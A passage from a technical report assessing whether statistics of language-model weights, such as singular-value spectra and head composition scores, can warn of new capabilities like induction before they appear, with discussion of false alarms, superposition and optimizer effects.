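Some outliers did keep growing late in training, but only in the attention input matrices of some layers, and those layers differed between model sizes. These outliers are the best candidates in the Pythia data for a late signal from the weights alone, but Conjecture didn't test whether any of them corresponded to a new capability.

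The directions are harder to use than the outliers. Conjecture described each direction by the 20 vocabulary tokens it affected most and compared these lists across checkpoints. Early directions were consistently uninterpretable, and they stayed that way long after the weight distribution had changed. Interpretable directions eventually formed, but their meanings drifted, and close matches to the final lists appeared only towards the end of training. So even if a monitor had detected a new direction soon after induction formed, a person inspecting it then probably could not have told what it was for.

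### The nearest results to a genuine lead

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a weight-only quantity changes before a named capability appears in a language model. The spectral edge in GPT-2 sometimes changed before the held-out loss did, but that loss isn't a named capability, and the order depended on the window.

Xu's study of attention circuits reports a signal at the right level of detail. Xu followed Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE through ten checkpoints each and computed a participation ratio for every head, which estimates how many directions the head's output uses. For every induction head sampled from the finished models, the ratio was elevated by the first checkpoint at which the head counted as an induction head, but this includes heads for which both happened at the same checkpoint. The calculation uses the heads' outputs on 2,000 artificial sequences containing repeated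 tokens, so it isn't weight-only and it assumes we already know to look for induction.

The strongest evidence that a weight-only measurement can provide information about when a capability becomes visible comes from the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that a model may already hold the information needed for a task before its readout can express it. In their example, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 prefers the wrong continuation, "is", after "The keys to the cabinet". When its readout is replaced with the one from the end of training and the internal vector is kept the same, it prefers "are".

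To follow the readout through training, He and colleagues fitted a single sparse dictionary to the rows of this matrix at 32 checkpoints. The dictionary represents each token's row as a combination of a few shared directions, which can grow, shrink or rotate over time. The method requires no text or labels. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most sharply between 0.4% and 1.1% of training, or roughly steps 512 to 1,600. Over the same period, word categories such as nouns for animals became recognisable in its rows.

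In small models trained on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, raising only the readout's learning rate made the readout develop earlier, and the models' answers sooner reflected the information the models already held. The final loss barely changed. So the readout, which can be studied from the weights alone, helps determine when an ability shows up in tests.

This is promising for early warning, because a monitor of the readout could in principle show that a model is about to express what it already encodes. He and colleagues didn't test that. They fitted the dictionary to all the checkpoints, including later ones that a live monitor wouldn't have, and they trained each small model only once. They also needed probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors with labelled examples, to find out what the model encodes. The readout's reorganisation alone wouldn't show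 which ability was about to appear.

The result also makes it harder to date capabilities by a model's output. A spectral signal that appears before the model's answers improve might precede only the change in the readout, with the ability already present inside the model. That doesn't seem to have happened with induction in Pythia, since Howe's score for induction attention, which doesn't pass through the readout, was still close to zero at step 512.

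## Can the signal say what is forming, and how often is it wrong?

Even if a statistic of the weights changed before a capability appeared, a developer would still need to know which capability was coming, because testing for everything is slow. The developer would also need to know how often the statistic changes for harmless reasons, because people soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

### Spectra and what a head does

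The most direct measurements of this link come from Xu's study of attention circuits in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which have 640 heads in total. For each head, Xu computed the stable rank, the largest singular value and a related measure of spread from the head's part of the layer's output matrix. Xu then compared these with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a head's output uses when the model runs on test sequences.

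Heads with a higher stable rank tended to have more varied outputs, but the link was modest. The rank correlation was 0.32 over all 640 heads, so either ranking accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. It was 0.16 in Pythia, 0.28 in OLMo and 0.38 in OLMoE. Heads whose outputs became more varied during training also tended to gain stable rank, but Xu found that the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions within a single head.

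None of the weight measures predicted how strongly a head performs induction. The largest correlation, positive or negative, was 0.29. Xu concludes that a head's spectrum reflects how much specialised work it does but not which work. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, since 0.29 is almost as large as the 0.32 that Xu counts as a real association. A correlation over all heads is also a poor test for a function that only ten of the 640 perform. If the three induction heads in Pythia 1B had the three highest stable ranks in the model, and the other 125 heads were in random order, the correlation would be only about 0.07. So the result makes a broad link between spectra and induction unlikely, but a few heads could still stand out. Li looked for such heads before the circuit formed and could not pick them out reliably.

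The signal that did rise early in Xu's study came from the heads' outputs. These are the readings for the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B. The last column shows how much attention the head pays to the token that induction should find, as a multiple of what it would pay if it spread its attention evenly:

| Tokens of training | Participation ratio | Attention to the induction target |
|---|---|---|
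| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 172 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 182 |

Xu counts a head as an induction head once the last column passes 50, and on that basis reports a roughly twelvefold lead, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion tokens. But this series has no measurements between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, and in a separate calibration of the same model, Xu found a head that already scored 125 at 2.1 billion. The lead over the capability is therefore at most fourfold from the same starting point. The ratio also halved after its first rise, which would have confused anyone monitoring it during training.

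This signal has to be computed from inputs, and even when those inputs are sequences that exercise induction, a high ratio doesn't identify the function. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper, Xu ranked the heads of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by the same measure, summed over training. Of the top 30, 14 mostly attended to the current token, 9 attended to the previous one, 5 were induction heads and 2 had no clear pattern. In Pythia 410M, only 3 of the 11 induction heads ranked in the top 30. Xu therefore adds a second step that measures where each head attends. If a spectrum of activations on induction sequences can't distinguish induction from other functions, the stable rank of a weight matrix is unlikely to do so.

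### Alarms from harmless changes

In Xu's panel, the participation ratio gave its longest warnings, two to four checkpoints, for heads that were turning into attention sinks. An attention sink is a head that puts much of its attention on the first token of a text, whatever the text contains. Attention sinks are common in trained language models, and a wave of new ones doesn't mean the model has learned to do anything new.

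Such waves can be large. In OLMo 1B, no head was a sink at 52 billion tokens, 7% were at 117 billion, and 70% were at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in Xu's sample. About 160 of the model's 256 heads therefore became sinks between the last two checkpoints, long after the model had formed its three induction heads by 23 billion tokens. Those two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

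Xu identified the sinks from attention patterns, not weights. Some weights must have changed, but not necessarily those in the heads themselves, because a change in how an early layer represents the first token could redirect many heads at once. Xu expects OLMo's weight spectra to show a sharp transition at this point but hasn't tested this. If they do, the biggest event in the run would be a false alarm for anyone looking for new capabilities.

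Calibrating on a similar model might not help. OLMoE trained on the same text collection as OLMo 1B, but its share of sinks rose gradually, from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 51% at 419 billion. Heads also join and leave the induction circuit during training while the model keeps the ability, which could set off further alarms.

A change in training data can also trigger an alarm. When Xu's GPT-2 switched to a second collection of web text at step 17,800, three statistical methods found a break in the spectral edge at steps 18,000, 18,200 and 18,000, which is 200 to 400 steps after the switch. Xu presents this sensitivity as a strength. It would help a developer who suspected that the data had changed by accident, but one who had changed it on purpose would already know.

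It isn't clear that the new text caused the reaction, because the learning rate changed from a decaying schedule to a constant value at the same step. The edge was also least reliable just after the switch. When Xu computed the edge's position separately from the odd and even rows of each window, the two results agreed in 42 of 50 windows, and most of the disagreements fell between steps 18,200 and 19,400.

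*Spectral Probe-Circuits* appears to study the same run and finds no matching change in the model's circuits. At the end of training on each collection, the same five heads performed induction and 20.1% of heads were sinks. Both collections are English web text, so a switch to code or another language might have changed the circuits more.

### Naming a function from the weights

A head's weights can show what it does if we use more than their singular values. Elhelo and Geva (2024) do this in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* for six published models with up to 70 billion parameters, without running them. They multiply a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, on one side and by the readout on the other. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row for "France" and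 the column for "Paris" shows how strongly the head raises "Paris" when it attends to "France".

To test a head for a particular function, such as naming capitals, they collect pairs of countries and capitals. They count how often the right capital has one of the ten highest scores in the country's row, or one of the 25 highest for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as performing the function if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs. They chose that threshold after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones, which serve as a noise baseline.

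They tested 20 such functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for capitals had a correlation of 0.85 with the heads' outputs when the model read a sentence about each country. The correlation was 0.95 for copying names but only 0.46 for linking companies and products. Removing the heads that scored highest for capitals cut one model's accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, but barely changed its accuracy on unrelated tasks. Removing random heads left its accuracy on capitals at 95%. The labels didn't always cover everything the heads did, since removing the heads for comparatives (such as "big" to "bigger") also cut accuracy on unrelated tasks from 92% to 63%.

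Elhelo and Geva also looked for functions they hadn't listed. For each head, they found the tokens it amplifies most, took the highest-scoring outputs for those tokens, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe the pattern. This gave descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps a day to a month and a month to a year. So a developer wouldn't need a complete list of functions in advance, but the pattern must still be recognisable from lists of words.

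Beren Millidge and Sid Black also read functions from weights, noticing in 2022 that the singular directions of a transformer's weight matrices are often interpretable. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites this observation in support of its own method. *Beyond Components* reports that a single head can hold several independent computations along different singular directions, so one label per head may not be enough.

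The main limitation for early warning is that all these methods describe functions a finished model already performs. A head scores well for capitals because it already promotes the right capitals. One could apply Elhelo and Geva's test to successive checkpoints, and a score that climbed from 2% to 10% might provide a warning before the model could answer questions. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. It would also face the problem Conjecture found in Pythia, where directions from early in training made no sense when translated into words.

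The test would probably miss the previous-token head, the one precursor that researchers understand well, because it uses only the OV matrix and ignores the QK matrix, which determines where a head attends. A previous-token head is useful for induction because of where it attends. Its output feeds into a later head's keys, so it needn't resemble any list of words. An induction head would show up only as one of the many heads that copy tokens.

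### What a scored forecast looks like

Howe's work on induction is the best available standard for an early warning, because Howe predicts when the capability will arrive and then counts the errors. The experiment used 45 small transformers and an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. Thirty of the models had two layers and differed only in their random seed, and all of them learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The other 15 were blocked from learning it, ten by training on the same language without repetition and five by having only one layer.

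The alarm goes off when a head in the first layer reaches a previous-token score of 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 30 seeds, the alarms went off in nearly the same order as the models learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to induction. Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the model had learned induction.

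Howe used 15 of the seeds to measure how much the lead varies, then used the alarm to forecast when each of the other 15 would learn induction. The forecast intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the true date in all 15 runs. The 30 dates span 1,750 steps, so the alarm gives a range about one-sixth as wide as knowing only when such models usually learn induction.

None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm, but they turned out to be an easy test. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms. They didn't form, and the highest score in those runs was 0.061. In a language where each token depends only on the one before it, a model gains nothing by looking further back than the current token unless the text repeats.

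### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe then designed a second language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even when nothing repeats. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400. Ordinary text is probably closer to this language than to the first, because two tokens of context usually predict the next one better than one does. The simple rule's lack of false alarms on the first language may therefore not carry over to models trained on real text.

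The fix was to raise an alarm only when previous-token attention and the first signs of progress on repeated text appeared at the same evaluation. This combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs on the second language or in the ten runs without repetition on the first. In the ten runs that learned induction on the second language, the alarms came in the order in which the models learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Zero false alarms in ten runs is still consistent with a true rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The rule also relies partly on an ordinary behavioural test, which a developer could run without knowing anything about the circuit.

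For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule and published it in a time-stamped code repository before training the models it would be scored on:

| What changed | Forecasts that contained the true date | Median lead | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| A new language of the first type | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

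The fixed lead of 975 steps passed both tests, but Howe then found settings where it failed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and capability 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. The alarm's timing relative to induction was more stable. In 80 runs across both languages and all settings, the alarm typically sounded when 84% of the steps to induction had passed, with a range of 74% to 90%. Howe's final rule therefore multiplies the alarm step by a range of factors instead of adding a fixed number of steps. If the alarm sounds at step 5,000, the rule forecasts induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a blind test at a new learning rate, induction arrived inside the forecast interval all five times. Howe doesn't know why the proportion is so steady, or whether it would hold for another capability.

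Public checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo 1 had a previous-token score of 0.43, but its advantage on repeated text was 0.71 nats, below the 2-nat threshold for induction. It passed the threshold by 12 billion. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 scored 0.22 and had no advantage on repeated text. It had passed the threshold by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion. Howe chose these thresholds before looking at either model. The checkpoints are too far apart to test the 84% figure, and there are no blocked versions of these models for measuring false alarms.

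This is much stronger evidence of useful warning than anything published for weights alone. But it comes from one researcher studying one capability, and the blind tests rely on Howe's own records because no outside body held the predictions. The signal also needs chosen inputs, so a monitor limited to weights can't use it.

### The spectral probe that failed

The label-free spectral probe from Howe's grokking experiments resembles the weight-only methods more closely. Its apparent lead of 34,200 steps failed confirmation, and the probe had mostly been reacting to changes in the training recipe.

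Howe doesn't say whether the probe was computed from weights or activations, so its failure isn't direct evidence against weight-only signals, but they could fail in the same way. Howe's grokking experiments included changes to the recipe that moved the date of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. A statistic that responds to the recipe would seem to predict the date, even if it had no connection with the model's progress. Weight spectra respond strongly to the recipe, and most of the controls in Xu's grokking study differed from the successful runs in their weight decay.

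Howe also found a group of runs where no method worked. These were modular-arithmetic models that had built the internal structure of the solution but were prevented from generalising. They showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking, so no rule could catch the successful runs while keeping false alarms below 5%. A precursor can evidently form in full without the capability following, so even a weight-only monitor that detected the structure perfectly would raise false alarms in such runs.

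### Many matrices, many false alarms

Howe's simple rule checks for one pattern, but a monitor for unnamed capabilities has to check everything, so it has many more chances to be wrong. A model with 80 layers and six weight matrices per layer has 480 matrices. Checking one statistic for each matrix at 100 checkpoints gives 48,000 readings. If the statistic wrongly crosses its threshold 0.1% of the time, the run produces 48 false alarms on average. If five real capabilities also set off one alarm each, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

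A finer search produces more false alarms. With 64 heads per layer and separate QK and OV products, the same model has 10,240 products and gives more than a million readings, with about 1,000 false alarms at the same error rate. Composition scores are even harder to monitor, because a model with 100 layers of 100 heads has about 50 million pairs of heads, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms at every checkpoint.

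These averages hold whether or not the errors are independent, but false alarms will probably come in runs because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. If each run lasted ten checkpoints, the 48 alarms would amount to about five separate incidents. Requiring several matrices to cross their thresholds together would remove more of the random errors. It would not prevent false alarms caused by a change of data or the formation of many new attention sinks, since these could affect many matrices at once.

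The standard correction is to make each threshold stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run below 5%, the false-alarm rate per reading must be about one in a million. If the noise is bell-shaped, that means raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.7 standard deviations above the average. The alarm then comes later, because a new component has to grow further out of the noise to set it off.

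It is also difficult to know where a one-in-a-million threshold lies. A calibration by Xu shows the problem, though with attention patterns rather than weights. At five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, Xu measured how strongly the heads attended to randomly chosen positions, which should show no induction. The 99th percentile of these scores was stable, between 1.5 and 2.1. The highest score ranged from 7 to 767, and at four of the five checkpoints it was above 50, Xu's threshold for an induction head. Xu traces these extremes to heads that happened to favour the position chosen at random. A monitor with tens of thousands of readings depends on such rare extremes, which are harder to measure than typical noise.

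A developer could avoid the problem by tracking fewer numbers. Xu's spectral edge gives one ratio per checkpoint for the whole model, so with 100 checkpoints and an error rate of 0.1% per checkpoint, at most one run in ten would produce a false alarm. But the ratio doesn't show which layer or head has changed. Tracking a few matrices would show the location and keep the number of readings low, but the developer would have to know beforehand where the capability would form.

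## Superposition, distributed mechanisms and scale

Tracking a few matrices helps only if a new capability visibly changes their spectra, and it may not. A layer can store many features in overlapping directions, so adding one more may hardly alter its singular values. A capability can also depend on a connection between heads that forms while each head's own spectrum stays the same.

### More features than dimensions

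A feature is something, such as "this word is a city", that a model represents as a direction in its internal vectors. For vectors with d numbers, there are only d directions at right angles to each other, but language has far more than d features. Models can represent more than d features by using directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one sentence.

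The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Their unit directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, so a layer that sets negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. When two are active together, each has a reading of only 0.5, which does little harm if this is rare.

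With these directions as its columns, the matrix has two perpendicular rows, and the squared entries of each row add up to 1.5, so both singular values are √1.5, or about 1.22. The spectrum has only two values for three features, and neither value corresponds to a single feature. A matrix that stored two features at right angles with strength 1.22 and ignored the third input would have the same spectrum.

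When 10d unit-length features are spread evenly over d dimensions, every singular value is √10, or 3.16. If the model learns one more unit-length feature, one singular value rises to √11, or 3.32, and the others don't change. If the new feature has only a tenth of that length, the singular value rises to √10.01, an increase of about 0.05%.

In a perfectly even arrangement, a value of 3.32 would still stand out. But if the 10d features point in random directions, their singular values fill the range from 2.16 to 4.16, and 3.32 falls in the middle. Under the outlier threshold from random-matrix theory, a new feature must then be √(1 + √r) times as strong as the existing ones to stand out, where r is the number of features per dimension. That is 1.4 times for one feature per dimension, 2.0 times for ten and 3.3 times for a hundred. Real models probably lie between the even and random cases,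 because training tends to push apart features that interfere with each other.

Subtracting one checkpoint from the next makes a new feature much easier to detect. Suppose there are ten features per dimension, and each old feature moves in a random direction by 1% of its length between the two checkpoints. By the same formula, the new feature is detectable in the difference once it reaches about 2% of an ordinary feature's strength. If the old features move by 10%, it has to reach about 20%. The comparison therefore works best when the checkpoints are close together and the rest of the matrix is changing little, so it is better suited to capabilities that form late in training.

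### Learning at the bottom of the spectrum

Outliers can also appear below the bulk if the matrix is not square. In a square random matrix the bulk starts at zero, so nothing can fall below it. In a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, a common shape for feed-forward layers, the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in suitable units, and training can push a singular value down to 0.3 as easily as up to 1.7.

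*Small Singular Values Matter* tests whether small singular values affect a model's predictions. The experiment sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia 410M into ten equal groups by size. It then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing any of the middle groups.

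The small singular values also seem to acquire their role late in training. In one layer of the same model, the directions with the largest singular values had begun to line up with the main directions of the activations by step 1,000. For one of the two feed-forward matrices, the directions with the smallest values did so only in the later phases of training. A deeper layer showed no such alignment at the end. There is similar evidence from fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions made little difference, but removing them afterwards cut accuracy sharply.

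A monitor can account for these low values with little computation by counting outliers at both ends of the spectrum. However, nobody has linked a low outlier to a specific capability, and measuring alignment with activations requires data.

The paper also found that attention output matrices stayed close to random in all three models it studied, including Llama 3.1 8B. Xu used output matrices to look for a link between a head's spectrum and induction. That link may have been so weak partly because the output matrix reflects less of what a head learns than the query, key and value matrices do.

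### A new connection between ordinary heads

Composition between heads causes a different problem, which would remain even if every feature had its own dimension. An earlier head might write a trace of the previous token in one direction, while a later head's keys read from a direction at right angles to it. The composition score between the two heads is then zero, and the later head can't use the trace. If training rotates the earlier head's output towards the direction that the later head reads, the score rises to 0.5 after 30 degrees of rotation and to 1 after 90 degrees. The singular values of both heads stay the same throughout, but the pair gains a function that neither head has alone.

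Real mechanisms often involve more than two heads. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 heads that mattered most when Pythia 410M copied one string with the 16 that mattered most when it copied another. In the seven runs they could compare, the two sets shared about six heads on average. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but the model still used partly different heads for two examples of the same simple task.

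The heads involved also change while the capability persists. Xu screened every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at each checkpoint for attention to the token that induction should find. The overlap between the heads that passed when induction formed and those that passed at the end of training, measured as the number that passed both times divided by the number that passed at either time, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In Pythia, five heads passed at formation and three at the end, with two in common.

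The three figures describe two different processes. None of OLMo's heads dropped out, so its 0.33 means only that one of the three final heads arrived before the others. In Pythia and OLMoE, later heads replaced earlier ones, and some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern completely. One OLMoE head fell from 156 times the attention expected by chance to about chance level.

A head can stop looking like an induction head and still contribute to induction, so Xu also silenced heads and measured accuracy on artificial induction sequences:

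| Heads silenced | Loss of accuracy when induction formed | Loss of accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early heads that became attention sinks | 10.2 points | None |
| OLMoE: all early heads that lost the pattern | 10.3 points | 4.0 points |
| OLMoE: one of these, now attending to earlier copies of the current token | | 3.1 points |
| OLMoE: another of these, now an attention sink | | 0.3 points |
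| OLMoE: heads that joined late | 1.7 points | 4.3 points |
| OLMoE: a head that never had the induction pattern | | 3.2 points |

Losses of 3 or 4 points are large here, because accuracy at the end of training was only about 4% to 5%. In Pythia, the early heads had left the mechanism. In OLMoE, some were still part of it but had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token. The head in the last row did this throughout training, and the screen never flagged it. Each model is a single training run, and which heads leave or join is probably a matter of chance.

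Turnover makes spectral changes in individual heads harder to interpret. A head's weights may reorganise because another head has taken over its function, even though the model as a whole has learned nothing new. Conversely, a head whose spectrum looks settled may become part of a new mechanism when a later head starts to read its output.

### Does an abrupt change have to be small?

If a capability appears when its last missing part forms, the final change in the weights might be too small to see in any spectrum. Two papers from mid-2026 find that capabilities appear abruptly.

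Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task to look for the cause of random timing. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each of which depended on three of the inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods between abrupt drops. During the drop they examined, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads together learned which inputs one output bit depended on. Models trained with different random seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

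The search for the right attention pattern caused the delay. When each output depended on eight inputs, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. After the researchers added a bias towards the correct pattern, it learned the task in under 1,000. More heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) proposes a stricter theory, in which a capability needs several parts, having all but one gives no benefit, and the slow step in training is a chance alignment of all the missing parts at once. Dong, an independent researcher whose preprint nobody seems to have replicated, tested this with tasks in which the answer is the parity of several bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). Knowing only some of the bits gives no information about the parity, so training doesn't reward partial progress. Models that already had some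 of the parts took about as long to learn the task as smaller circuits missing the same number. With three parts missing, the typical wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part task, 6,225 for a four-part task and 5,412 for a five-part task.

In the hardest settings of a related task, the waiting times were close to memoryless, meaning that how long a model had already trained gave almost no indication of how much longer it would take to learn the task. If large models learned capabilities this way, they would make no gradual progress for a statistic to track.

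Dong silenced attention heads one at a time in Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at early checkpoints, and tested seven capabilities, including copying and subject–verb agreement. Silencing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the capability, while silencing a random head left all of it. If each part contributed equally, between 50% and 83% should have remained. In all 32 cases, less remained than predicted.

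The 32 cases came from a pool of 120, by Dong's count. A case qualified only if it had at least two heads that were each necessary, meaning that silencing that head alone destroyed the capability. The low median is therefore partly a result of the selection. The pattern also fades in larger models and later in training. By the final checkpoints of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, no single head was necessary for copying, because several could do the same work.

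Dong's forecasts also suggest that induction isn't memoryless. Dong predicts that induction arrives after 1.24 times as many steps as the previous-token head, with a median error of 5% on six models left out of the fit. A memoryless wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so it couldn't be forecast that accurately. Howe's 30 small models all learned induction within a fairly narrow range of steps, which doesn't fit a memoryless process either. Dong accepts that learning in real models is far from a blind search and that parts useful by themselves form early.

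In Pythia, both events fall between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so their dates come from interpolation. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the readings Li and Howe reported for those checkpoints puts the previous-token head at about step 595 and induction at about step 729, a ratio of 1.22. The constant of 1.24 may therefore mostly reflect how far each score had risen by step 512.

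Neither paper measured how much the weights changed. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns, not weights, from one checkpoint to another, and Dong silenced heads and recorded when they appeared. Both papers show that behaviour changes abruptly, but that doesn't require a small or sudden change in the weights.

The softmax function, which turns attention scores into shares, can produce the jump by itself. Suppose a head must find one token among 1,000, and training steadily raises that token's score above the rest:

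| Score advantage | Share of attention on the right token |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 96% |

The score advantage grows evenly, but the attention pattern looks almost uniform for the first 40% of the growth and then changes quickly. In this case the weights change early and by a lot, so monitoring the head's QK matrix might reveal the change before any test does.

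Other capabilities may need much smaller changes. One task Baherwani and colleagues studied was indirect object identification, in which a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. One important head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards. If a head already attends to the two names but prefers the wrong one by 73% to 27%, a score change of 2 is enough to reverse the split. Giving even half the attention to one token among 1,000 takes a change of about 7.

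Dong also found that random noise in the weights destroys induction at a level 5.3 to 6.4 times lower than the level that destroys the previous-token head. This suggests that the connection between the heads is easily disrupted. But noise disturbs every weight at once, so this result doesn't show how much training had to change the weights to build the connection.

Researchers could settle the question with weights saved every few steps around a jump in capability. They could add the weight change across the jump to the earlier checkpoint, keep only the change's strongest directions, and find the smallest part that produces the capability. Comparing that part with the ordinary movement of the weights over the same steps would show whether a spectrum could have revealed the new capability.

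### Methods that separate what a spectrum mixes

Singular value decomposition fails in the three-feature example because it can return only directions at right angles. Sparse methods don't have that restriction. A sparse dictionary represents each row or column using only a few directions from a larger set, and it could recover all three features in the example.

The dictionary that He and colleagues fit to the readout matrix works in this way and needs no text. The readout is easier to work with than most matrices because each of its rows belongs to a known token. Rows and columns in the middle of a network have no such labels, and researchers usually fit sparse dictionaries to activations there instead, which requires running the model.

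Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to a whole model. It writes the weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. Because a component can include weights from several layers, it could in principle capture a mechanism that no single matrix contains. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced an approach of this kind in 2025 and tested it on small models whose mechanisms were already known. The method still needs data to find out which components each input needs. *Weight-based Decomposition* avoids data by studying a simplified type of feed-forward layer that can be analysed directly from its weights, but standard language models don't use that layer.

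Products of weights across layers can be analyzed without data, and they would detect the rotating head in the earlier example, but the number of combinations grows quickly with model size. Pythia 1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, which makes 7,680 pairs of heads in different layers. OLMo 1B has twice as many heads per layer and therefore four times as many pairs. A model with 100 layers of 100 heads has about 50 million pairs and about 160 billion chains of three.

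False alarms are a much bigger obstacle than computing power, even for the chains. An error rate of 0.1% would produce about 160 million false alarms at each checkpoint. If the results for pairs are stored and each head works in 100 dimensions, scoring every chain takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per checkpoint. For 1,000 checkpoints, that is about a hundred-thousandth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

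A developer could shorten the list by concentrating on QK matrices. Dong found that small Pythia models trained for too long on ordinary text could no longer learn induction when repeated text was later added to their training data. Replacing their query and key weights with fresh random values restored this ability in all six runs, while replacing the value and output weights restored it in none. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that attention patterns are the bottleneck, though both results concern capabilities that depend on attending to the right token. A capability based on facts stored in feed-forward layers might form elsewhere.

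### How large the tested models are

Weight-only analysis has reached much larger models after training than during it:

| What researchers computed from the weights | Largest finished model | Largest model followed through training |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of heads, from OV matrices (Elhelo and Geva) | 70 billion parameters | None |
| Singular values against the random bulk (*Small Singular Values Matter*) | 8 billion | 410 million |
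| Symmetry and rotation in QK matrices (Li) | 8 billion | 410 million |
| Stable rank of head output matrices (Xu) | 7 billion, 1 billion active per token | The same model |
| Overall shape of the spectrum (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Distribution of weights and singular values (Conjecture) | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Spectral edge of weight changes (Xu) | Not applicable | 124 million |

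Only the right-hand column is relevant to early warning. The largest model in that column is OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and it was measured with stable rank, which could not identify induction heads. The spectral edge, the method designed for live monitoring, was tested on the smallest model in the table.

Scale can also help, because the edge of the random bulk is sharper in wider matrices, which makes a weak outlier easier to recognise. The strength a feature needs to become an outlier depends on the number of features per dimension, not on width itself. A wider model has more dimensions to spread its features over, but it is unknown whether it also stores more features per dimension.

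Depth and the number of heads cause more trouble. The number of head pairs grows with the square of both, and additional heads give a model more places to build the same mechanism. Dong found that redundancy grew too, with the smallest group of heads whose removal destroys copying rising from one or two heads in the small and early models to three in the large and late ones. If several heads each carry part of a capability, the trace in each head's weights is weaker.

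Mixture-of-experts models have many more matrices and connections to search than dense models. In each layer of OLMoE, a router sends every token to 8 of 64 separate feed-forward networks, called experts. With 16 layers and three matrices per expert, that makes 3,072 feed-forward matrices, compared with 48 in a dense model of the same depth. There are about 139,000 pairs of an attention head and an expert that can read its output, compared with about 2,200 in the dense model. On average, each expert processes only an eighth of the tokens, so a capability could form in a few experts while most others hardly change.

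OLMoE also had the broadest turnover of the three models that Xu studied. Its induction heads changed, as did its heads that attend to the previous or current token, while those groups changed little in the two dense models. Since there is only one training run of each model, the difference could be due to the architecture or to chance.

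## How the optimizer shapes the spectrum

Two models with the same architecture and abilities can have different weight spectra, because the optimizer determines how each gradient changes the weights. A warning threshold that works for one training recipe may therefore fail when the developer changes the optimizer, the weight decay or the learning rate.

### One gradient, several possible updates

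The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, with its own singular values. Suppose they are 10, 1 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size, so the weights move 100 times as far along the first direction as along the third. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the three directions but sets every singular value to 1, so the weights move equally far along each. (It applies this to a running average of recent gradients, and only approximately.)

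Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, place both methods in one family, which raises each singular value to a power p:

| Power p | Strengths of the update | Stable rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 10, 1, 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 1/2 | 3.2, 1, 0.32 | 1.11 |
| 1/4 | 1.8, 1, 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 0 (Muon) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

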